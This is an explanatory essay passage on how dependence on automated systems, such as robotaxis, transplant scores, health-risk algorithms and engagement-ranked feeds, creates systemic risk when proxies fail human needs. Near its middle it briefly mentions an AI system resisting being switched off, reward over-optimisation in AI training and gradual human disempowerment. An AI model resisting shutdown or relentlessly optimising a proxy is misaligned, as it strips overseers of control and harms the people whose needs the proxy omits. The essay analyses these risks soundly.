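# How dependence on automated systems becomes a systemic risk when they fail human needs

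## The claim and the concepts it uses

Automated systems are machines, programs and AI models that do work or make decisions with little or no human action in each case. They drive taxis, rank patients for organ transplants, screen job applications and select what people read. Most optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a system may use minutes of use in place of enjoyment, or predicted survival in place of the benefit of a transplant. Writers on technology, economics and AI have argued that a society that becomes dependent on such systems can end up in a harmful state that nobody chose and that is hard to leave. This claim combines several ideas with separate histories, and whether it is true depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

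### Two ways to fail

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, counts over a hundred cars, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, with passengers stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports some minor collisions and says the suspected fault triggered safety stops. Stopping when something goes wrong is a sensible design for one car, but a hundred cars that stop together, with no driver aboard to move them, block a city's roads. This is an example of a sudden failure, in which an automated system stops or misbehaves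 and the functions that depend on it stop too.

A system can also do harm without breaking down. Britain's health service has used a Transplant Benefit Score to offer donor livers to most adult patients. NHSBT, the service's blood and transplant body, defines the score as a patient's predicted five-year survival with a particular donor's liver minus the same patient's predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score comes first. The score is a proxy for the goal, years of life, but it doesn't count any years after the fifth. Suppose a liver could give a 30-year-old woman 40 more years and a 65-year-old man 10. If both would be alive five years after surgery and have the same prospects without it, they score the same. If she is instead more likely than he is to survive five years on the waiting list, he scores higher.

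After the scheme came in, donor livers moved from younger to older patients. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias* reports that younger patients wait on average 156 days longer than people over 60, though the site takes this figure from another source, so the exact number calls for some caution. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the first two years, found that fewer patients died on the waiting list and that survival after surgery did not worsen. The scheme therefore did much of what its designers wanted. A persistent failure occurs when an automated system works as designed but keeps producing results that harm people. The liver score fits that description for younger patients, but much less clearly for patients as a whole.

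The Wuhan police could point to blocked roads, but a patient who waits five months longer has no error message to show anyone. The longer wait results from a time horizon that people chose for reasons they could defend. Such results rarely come from machines alone. They come from a socio-technical system, which is the combination of people, rules, organisations and machines that produces a result. The system is misaligned when its results do not meet the needs of the people it affects. The term "misaligned" does not imply that the software wants anything.

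### Autonomy, reliance and dependence

"Autonomous" has two largely unrelated meanings. A robotaxi is autonomous in that no operator steers it from moment to moment, though its owner still decides where it may drive, what it charges and whether it runs. Technological autonomy is the thesis that technology as a whole develops according to its own requirements and not by human choice, a view readers usually associate with Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner. A city full of driverless cars would not prove this thesis, since the city could still ban them. The thesis also doesn't require driverless machines, because a society could lose control of a road network on which humans do all the driving.

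Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, traces part of the confusion to the words themselves. "Autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and Kant used it for the will's capacity to give itself a law, which makes a person both free and answerable. "Automation" goes back to a verb for acting of oneself, offhand or by chance. Chiodo suspects that people call machines autonomous so that they can blame the machines for decisions. This is hard to test, but it is still a decent reason to call the machines automated, as a European expert group on the ethics of driverless vehicles did, and to keep "autonomy" for persons.

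The difference between reliance and dependence is important to the argument. Relying on a system means using it to perform a function. Reliance becomes dependence when it would be hard to end because the alternatives have weakened or gone. For example, an ambulance service might buy dispatch software. In the first year, a crash would delay ambulances by some minutes, because the dispatchers still know the streets, a map hangs on the wall and the crews have practised working by radio. Fifteen years later, the people who knew the streets have retired, the map was removed in a refurbishment, and the software has allowed the service to employ fewer dispatchers. A crash would now stop the ambulances, even if the software has improved.

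Reliance on an automated system becomes dependence when an organisation loses its fallback, which is another way to keep the function going when the system stops. Nothing in the software itself explains the change. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to dependence. An organisation may depend completely on a program it uses twice a year, while another that uses a program all day only relies on it because staff practise working without it.

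Dependence on a system can be good for people. Cities, for example, depend on piped water and are healthier for it. Dependence becomes a problem when the system does not give people what they need, so the claim requires some account of human needs.

### Needs, preferences and demand

A person may scroll through a video feed past midnight most nights and wish that she would stop. The company sells her attention to advertisers, so market demand for her scrolling is strong. Her own preferences are less clear, because she keeps watching but says she wants to sleep. An economist who infers preferences from choices will conclude that she prefers to watch.

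Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, sets out the two principles behind that inference: individuals are the best judges of their own interests, and their private choices should settle what the economy produces. He objects that people choose in ignorance and adjust their wants to what is available. His most useful objection here is that the reasoning is circular, because markets and institutions shape people's wants, and the wants they shape give no independent basis for judging them. A company reasons in this circular way when it cultivates a taste for its feed and then cites that taste as proof of the feed's value.

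Gough's alternative comes from *A theory of human need* (Doyal and Gough, 1991), which argues that all people have objective needs for health and autonomy. Doyal and Gough define a need as a goal whose frustration would seriously harm anyone, where serious harm means a disabling loss in the pursuit of one's own idea of a good life, whatever that idea is. Health means physical health, and autonomy means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy requires mental health, an understanding of one's own culture and some real opportunities to act. Human needs are therefore what people require to live, stay healthy and act as free agents, whether or not they ask or pay for it. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. Needs also differ from preferences because they have thresholds and because plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.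 For example, more education does not feed someone who is starving.

Someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it has an unmet need if the habit makes her lose enough sleep to damage her health or has weakened her ability to act on her own decisions. Otherwise, she has a regret but no unmet need. We therefore can't tell from high demand or complaints alone whether a system meets people's needs.

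*Human Scale Development* (1989), by the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his co-authors, gives a longer list of needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. It separates these needs from satisfiers, the means by which a culture meets them. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence. Some satisfiers do harm. A pseudo-satisfier gives a false sense of having met a need and may in time destroy the chance of meeting it. An inhibiting satisfier meets one need to excess and makes others harder to meet. A video feed might be a pseudo-satisfier of the need for affection, an inhibiting satisfier of the need for idleness, or a harmless pastime, and we could find out which only from evidence about its users.

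The book also makes an early claim similar to the one about automated systems, that people had grown more dependent on industrial production while becoming more alienated from it. It acknowledges that there is not enough evidence to be certain that the nine needs are constant across history and cultures. The shorter list of health and autonomy is easier to defend. Gough takes some confidence from a survey by Sabina Alkire, who found thirty-nine lists of this kind and wide overlap among the nine lists she examined most closely.

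A theory of human need raises the question of who can decide what other people need. Soper, in a review also titled *A Theory of Human Need*, expected some readers to find Doyal and Gough's project presumptuous, and Gough reports the harsher charge that such theories are "paternalist at best, totalitarian at worst". The fear is justified, because an official who has a list of needs and little respect for other people's choices can do a lot of harm.

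The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that the capacity to choose is itself one of the two basic needs, so anyone who overrides people's decisions for their own good must count that as a harm. Gough adds that the means of meeting needs vary from place to place, so choosing them requires both expert knowledge and the experience of the people concerned. Part of the objection remains, because he does not open the general character of basic needs to negotiation, and somebody must still decide how much health or autonomy is enough. But the objection applies only weakly to the scroller, because she herself wants to stop.

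### When a risk is systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that harm spreads through the links between parts of a system until it impairs a large share of the whole. When a large bank fails, for example, its creditors may fail, and then their creditors. A ferry sinking may kill hundreds of people, but it is not a systemic failure, because other ferries still sail. A systemic failure can also begin with something small.

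The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it from research on the bank runs of the 1930s to the regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. In a much-cited definition, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe it as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to its parts. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because it would exclude the standard example, the 2008 crisis, in which the financial system did not break down entirely.

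Hacker and colleagues draw four marks of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The harm reaches a large part of the system. It can be collective, meaning the loss of some social or institutional function beyond the losses of individuals. It may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections in ways that nobody can fully predict. Such spread is more likely under tight coupling, where links are so direct and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

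By these criteria, the Wuhan stoppage was a large fault but well short of a systemic one. It blocked roads for some hours in a city that had other vehicles and people to drive them. If ambulances and food deliveries had run on the same software, with no drivers left to call in, the same fault would have had much wider effects.

The size of a system is therefore a poor guide to the risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Hacker and colleagues object that this measures a component, whereas decades of research on finance suggest that systemic risk comes from interactions between components. The rule could miss a small program deep inside critical infrastructure and cover a huge model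 that few institutions use. Regulators can easily check the threshold, but Hacker and colleagues have the stronger argument because the threshold is itself a proxy, only loosely related to systemic risk.

Persistent failures can be systemic too. Hacker and colleagues observe that AI combines the sudden cascades seen in finance with the slower effects of online platforms, which change what people know and how they behave long after any single incident. Their example is a leading language model with biased outputs. Even if no part of it crashed, it would carry the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

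### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the claim comes down to five premises and two conclusions.

- P1. Automated systems pursue proxies, and hard pursuit of a proxy can harm human needs.
- P2. Errors persist when the people they harm cannot correct them.
- P3. Reliance weakens skills and fallbacks.
- P4. Shared systems make failures coincide.
- P5. Leaving becomes more costly with time.
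- C1. Dependence on automated systems can therefore hold a society in a harmful state that nobody chose.
- C2. That state could become permanent.

P1 concerns proxy failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes the real goal worse. Such a failure does limited damage if a complaint gets it fixed, so the argument also needs P2. Chiodo describes complaining to Google without success when it displayed the wrong university beside her name. She repeatedly sent corrections with links to official pages, and each time she got an identical refusal from an address that took no replies. She finally traced the error to a former publisher's website and talked to a person there, who changed the page, and Google's entry was then corrected. The error was embarrassing for her, but being unable to correct a welfare payment or a medical record would be serious.

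P3 and P4 bear mainly on sudden failure. They would explain why nobody is ready to take over when a system stops, and why many systems stop at once. P5 describes how lock-in develops, a state in which a worse option stays in use because leaving it is too hard for each party. P3 contributes to lock-in because each lost skill makes it harder to go back.

In C1, "nobody chose" means that no one chose the combined result of many decisions, each of which was reasonable from the buyer's position. People did make the individual decisions, as when the ambulance service chose its software and the designers of the liver score chose a period of five years. "Harmful" has to mean harmful compared with some arrangement that people could have had instead. If an automated system meets needs badly but better than the clerks or committees it replaced, a society that keeps it has made a reasonable choice and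 is not in a trap. A defender of automation can therefore accept every premise and still dispute C1 case by case.

The premises also describe tendencies, which institutions can counteract. In a society with quick appeals and well-rehearsed fallbacks, P1 could hold in full without leading to C1. How often institutions fail to counteract these tendencies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between hospitals and social media.

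C2 does not follow from the five premises. Even if changing course becomes harder, a society might still do it after a disaster or an election, and societies sometimes do change course despite great difficulty. To establish permanence, the argument needs the further premise that people lose the means to change course, such as their bargaining power, their knowledge of how things work or their control of government. Some AI researchers defend a premise of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment. It needs separate support because a society could be stuck in the way C1 describes for decades and still have the power to get out.

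## When optimising a proxy harms what it stands for

A sensible proxy can still do harm when people or machines pursue it hard enough. This is the theoretical half of P1, and researchers studied it long before anyone applied it to AI. Two versions of the idea, one from economics and one from social science, are named after the people who proposed them.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s several central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for the money supply. They chose measures of money that had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but those relationships then broke down. In a recollection reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the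 authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the statistical regularities the law concerns are real, but depend on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the figures. A central bank that starts using the money supply to guide policy changes those institutions, and banks and traders adapt.

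The social scientist Donald Campbell was interested in how people behave when others judge them by a number. *Building less-flawed metrics* contrasts his observation that people exploit the metric with Goodhart's observation that an inference about a system fails when the system's rules change. The usual example of Campbell's law is a school test. The scores reflect what pupils know as long as teachers teach the subject, but a school whose funding depends on the scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test instead.

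*The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits the most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to later work by Strathern on how universities measure quality. This wording is too strong, since it implies that every target ruins its measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a more believable pattern in which a metric helps people to improve a system until they rely on it so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful.

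### How a proxy and its goal come apart

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that these laws and many similar ones describe a single process, in which a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy for it. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, the French colonial government wanted fewer rats because it feared plague, so it paid residents one cent for every rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, which could still breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

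The government could hardly have paid residents directly for reducing the rat population, because nobody could count the living rats, let alone work out how much each resident had contributed. John and colleagues think that proxies are almost unavoidable for such reasons. Regulators cannot observe abstract goals directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and they need a single scale for ranking their options. They may also have to decide before the outcome is known. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, whose editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they publish it. Anyone who designs a score for donor livers has a similar problem, because nobody can wait forty years to see how long a transplant lasts.

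According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure only if it has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that do little for the goal. Those ways often take less effort (breeding a rat is easier than catching one in a sewer), so agents trying to minimise effort tend to find them, and they search harder when the stakes are higher.

A proxy can fail without anyone cheating, or even thinking. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 of them competing for 13 places. According to John and colleagues, speed is a proxy for health, and the infants have evolved exceptionally strong forearms in response, at the expense of the rest of their bodies. A published reply denies that this race is a proxy failure. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on what goal we attribute to the mother, but either way, proxy failure doesn't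 require intention. In a video feed that ranks by clicks, the "agents" are the videos, and selection alone will fill the feed with whatever gets clicked.

John and colleagues use "failure" loosely, for any divergence between proxy and goal, but P1 requires the real goal to get worse. A proxy can diverge from the goal without harming it. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions and uses the cosine of the angle between them to measure how much of the goal the proxy captures. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so someone who cares only about the proxy still advances the goal, at half the rate. At 90 degrees that person contributes nothing to the goal, and beyond 90 degrees they harm it. In Braganza's simulations of competing agents, gaming levelled off at a point that depended on how much of the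 goal the proxy captured and how strongly the agents wanted to do their jobs well.

Other forces also limit this pressure. Suppose a company rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make. The staff will make short, useless calls, but if the company loses enough sales as a result, its managers will change the rule or it will go bankrupt. Many employers avoid the problem by paying fixed wages, which fits economic models showing that pay should depend less on a measure the easier it is to distort. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory whose customers could not buy from anyone else. It made millions of flimsy nails when the planners counted nails, and one gigantic nail when they weighed them. John and colleagues conclude that proxy failure may be persistent and far-reaching where regulators face few constraints. Competition is only a partial safeguard,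 however, because it selects for profit, which is itself a proxy and leaves out harms such as pollution.

One commentary on the article questions how general the process is. It argues that rules of thumb also rely on proxies but do not fail through feedback, perhaps because whoever sets the rule and whoever follows it have the same goal. A hiker who turns back when half her water is gone uses the water as a proxy for distance, and nobody gains by distorting it. This is a fair limit on the theory, because it shows that using a proxy is not enough to cause trouble. It is less reassuring about automated systems, because designers use proxies when they cannot put the real goal into a program, so the program does not share that goal.

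### A model with limited resources

Rat farmers and schools respond to a target in ways that the people who set it did not expect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a proxy can do damage even if nobody responds to it. In the paper's model, the damage requires only an incomplete proxy, a machine that optimises it, and limited resources.

The state of the world is a list of *n* features, such as people's health, their leisure or the beauty of their surroundings. More of any feature is better if nothing else changes. True value, *u*, depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*) because the designers could not measure or list the rest. Every feature uses up resources, which limits the possible combinations. Each feature also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high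 as resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. This would free some resources, which the machine could use to increase a feature that the proxy does include, and the proxy would rise. The process therefore could not yet have settled down.

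A machine can harm the things its designers left out of the proxy without being hostile to them, because those things use resources that could raise the proxy instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best arrangement gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, optimising it gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about any real platform.

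The theorem does not yet show that optimising a proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that reducing the features a proxy omits to their minimum values "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if a proxy for a good bridge leaves out decorative lamps, the best bridge may have none.

### A worked example

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines when optimising a proxy causes harm. In one example, true value is the sum of two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

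Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6. This uses 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units of resources. The model does not specify the machine's route, but a natural one is to spend the spare resources first and then cut *y*.

| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | Resources used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare resources spent on *x* | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
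| *y* cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| *y* cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| *y* cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage. True value rises at first, returns to where it began and then drops well below that. The trades get worse because each further increase in *x* takes more resources, while each cut to *y* frees fewer. The last cut gives up a whole unit of beauty for 0.08 of a unit of happiness. The machine still makes it because the proxy rises slightly and doesn't count beauty. The best state possible with the available resources is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64.

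If the world instead starts at (2, 2), where true value is 4, the machine ends in the same corner, (4.25, 0), but the final value of 4.25 is slightly better than the starting value. On the way, the world passes through (4, 2), where the value is 6, so most of the possible gain is lost again. Still, someone choosing between this machine and no change at all should choose the machine.

### When full optimisation must do harm

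Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition for harm is one that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, the states that are at least that good and within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. In other words, anyone who keeps changing the state in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level if and only if this condition holds, provided that the floor of a feature missing from the proxy is low enough. If beauty could fall to −100 in the example, the machine would end with a true value of about −96.

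Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example for every starting point, including (2, 2), from which the proxy did no harm because the floor at 0 limited the loss. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible score, though a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, Neth rescales *x* + *y* to between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>). This changes only the scale, not the ranking of states, and the machine still ends in the corner, far from the best state, but Compactness now fails. That seems decisive against Compactness as an account of proxy failure, though the theorem about floors does not depend on it.

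Neth proposes two replacement conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible true value keeps at least one feature omitted from the proxy above its minimum. Given the theorem, this guarantees that fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. To guarantee that it also makes things worse than they are now, Neth needs the second condition, Actual Balance. This holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state.

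The example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points, because the best state has plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because the highest value possible without beauty is 4.25, which is less than the 6 at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at (2, 2). Neth also measures the loss. Compared with the best state, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, and it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to find out true value and pursue it directly. Compared with the starting point, optimising the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

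Neth's conclusion depends heavily on Actual Balance, the assumption that losing a certain feature altogether would be worse than the present. The theorem shows that optimising the proxy leads to that loss. A defender of targets can therefore accept the mathematics but deny that the features outside a given proxy matter so much. Neth argues that they do, since the present world is "somewhat balanced" and there is often some reason for the way things are. In his example, an academic department that counts publications might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

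This reasoning is strongest when the proxy omits human needs, and much weaker when it omits only conveniences. One need cannot offset another, so if optimising a proxy reduces people's sleep or safety to a minimum, they are worse off almost regardless of what else improves. The example also suggests that crude targets do the most good where conditions are already bad, and the most damage where people start with a tolerable balance.

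The model has serious limits, most of which Neth acknowledges. It describes the end point of optimisation but not how quickly a system reaches it, and a system that stops early may never become harmful. It largely leaves out uncertainty, although a brief appendix suggests treating each feature as an expected value. Nobody in the model games the proxy or reacts to it, so the model does not cover cases like the rat farmers. Neth's argument also concerns proxies that measure part of what matters, whereas many real proxies are only correlated with it, as step counts are with health. The theorem about floors can be extended to some of these. The machine in the model can also trade away any feature, while a real system may have no control over most of them.

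The pattern of early gains and later losses also appears outside toy examples. Neth cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found similar curves when they trained AI systems against a simplified model of the reward. Neth expects proxy failure to matter more for AI than for individual people because training optimises the proxy heavily and a single system may serve a large part of the world.

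### Remedies and what they assume

Neth argues that giving a machine coherent preferences does not remove the need to specify what matters. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. One such axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But the axioms do not restrict what the function contains, so a machine that consistently maximised rats' tails would obey them too. The machine could instead learn its users' preferences, but that is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

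A more promising idea is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At (4, 2) in the example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, because the same resources produce four times as much of it. In a world with more features, the designers would put the most and the least sensitive ones into the proxy, keep the others constant, and revise the choice at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state under Compactness and some further assumptions.

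However, Neth points out that this requires designers to measure every feature and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Keeping the other features constant is also difficult when nobody has a full list of them, but it helps a lot where it is possible. A machine that had to leave beauty at 3 would stop at a true value of 6.58, close to the best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the machine must not change the world too quickly for people to react. Using several proxies at once is easier, and Neth thinks it can help, but they may all leave out the same thing if nobody can measure it.

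Neth's third remedy, which he calls "chill optimization", is less demanding. Overseers need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. They choose the best proxy available and optimise it for as long as true value rises. When true value starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. In the example, this would halt the machine at 6.58 from the first starting point and at 6 from the second. The method does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since a bad proxy may do harm from the first step, but it does prevent the machine from continuing all the way to the corner as true value falls.

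It can be hard to tell even whether optimising a proxy is helping or harming. Harm may take years to appear, and unrelated events can hide it or be mistaken for it. A natural disaster, for example, could make things worse while the proxy is doing some good. Someone must also be able to stop the system. Neth notes that an AI system might resist being switched off, though he thinks that problem is easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every state of the world. He leaves aside the legal and institutional reasons people may have to keep using a failing proxy. It also matters whose losses the overseers look at. An overseer of Britain's liver score who watched only total deaths, for example, would have seen no reason to stop using it.

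## Proxies for human needs in health care, social media and AI assistants

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how optimizing a proxy can damage whatever the proxy leaves out, but not whether a particular system in use is doing so. Finding that out requires evidence about the need itself, gathered separately from the proxy, because a system built to optimize a proxy will usually score well on it. Researchers have collected such evidence on a risk score for American patients, the feed of Twitter (now X) and an AI assistant.

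### Predicted cost as a proxy for illness

Many health systems in the United States run care management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to rank patients. They want to pick the patients who would benefit most and, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Need, like benefit, is hard to measure. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, developers therefore often design the software to predict how much a patient's care will cost.

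Cost is an imperfect proxy for medical need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but spending also depends on whether they get treatment. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic, sees a doctor every month and costs $8,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work, rarely sees a doctor and costs $4,000. Software that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the first patient well above the second. The second would have to become much sicker before his care cost $8,000. Among patients with the same score, those with poorer access to care will therefore tend to be sicker.

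*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that used health care costs as a proxy for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the number of places stayed the same, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would get help, and some less sick White patients would lose their places.

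The software was predicting the wrong thing, a problem researchers call label bias, so better predictions would not have solved it. Unlike the damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm was present from the first day of use and did not depend on anyone gaming the score or optimising it harder.

The study shows that sicker patients missed out on help that a better target would have given them, though it does not show that the programme made patients worse off than they would have been without one. The comparison with a better target is the relevant one for C1, because the health systems could have used that target.

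One study of one algorithm cannot establish how common the problem is. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues warned that their results, from a single academic medical centre, might not apply elsewhere. Still, the problem could affect many people, since *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* says that the algorithm guides the management of chronic illness for over 70 million people in the United States.

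Some things have improved since 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues went on to develop a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, from 2022, tells evaluators to ask whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, a question that would have caught the fault. However, in 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased. There is also a lot to check. One organisation that pays for care, quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, said it used algorithms in almost every aspect of its business, including marketing.

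### Engagement as a proxy for what people value

A social media company has to choose which few posts to show each user. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that people write about 400 million posts a day on X, while a user reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep users entertained so that they see advertisements, but that aim is too general for a program to use when choosing between two posts. Companies therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

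The human need at stake is less obvious on social media than in a hospital. The closest is autonomy, which depends partly on understanding one's own society. Nobody can directly measure how a feed affects that understanding. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used a rougher test in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, asking users what they thought of individual tweets.

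In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets in random order and asked what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made the participant feel, whether it was political, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

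People choose whom to follow, so a feed may be angry simply because its owner follows angry people. Milli and colleagues used the chronological set as a baseline to estimate what the ranking added to those choices. The table gives some of the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological set. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

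| Effect of engagement ranking, compared with chronological order | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 in each case), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

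The last row of the table is the most important for P1. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking to those shown in chronological order. The engagement ranking did worse on politics, where it favoured tweets that people reacted to but would rather not have seen. Even there the effect was small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

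One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each participant the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that they had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The calmer feed might therefore also have confirmed what users already believed.

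This is a drawback, since understanding one's society requires some contact with people who disagree, but it may not be a lasting one. The simulation chose from only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer showed users more tweets from their own side. What people say they want is still only a proxy for what they need, but for political content it is a better one than engagement.

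A more recent study suggests that some kinds of engagement are a poor guide to users' values when ranking posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15).

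Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the misalignment. Likes and reposts tended to match people's values, but replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. A person who replies to a post may be arguing with it. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may receive more like it, and argue again. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The misalignment is much clearer for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

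### What feeds do to people over weeks

People who feel worse about their opponents right after reading a tweet may not become more hostile to them. Two experiments followed users for longer, and their results seem at first to conflict.

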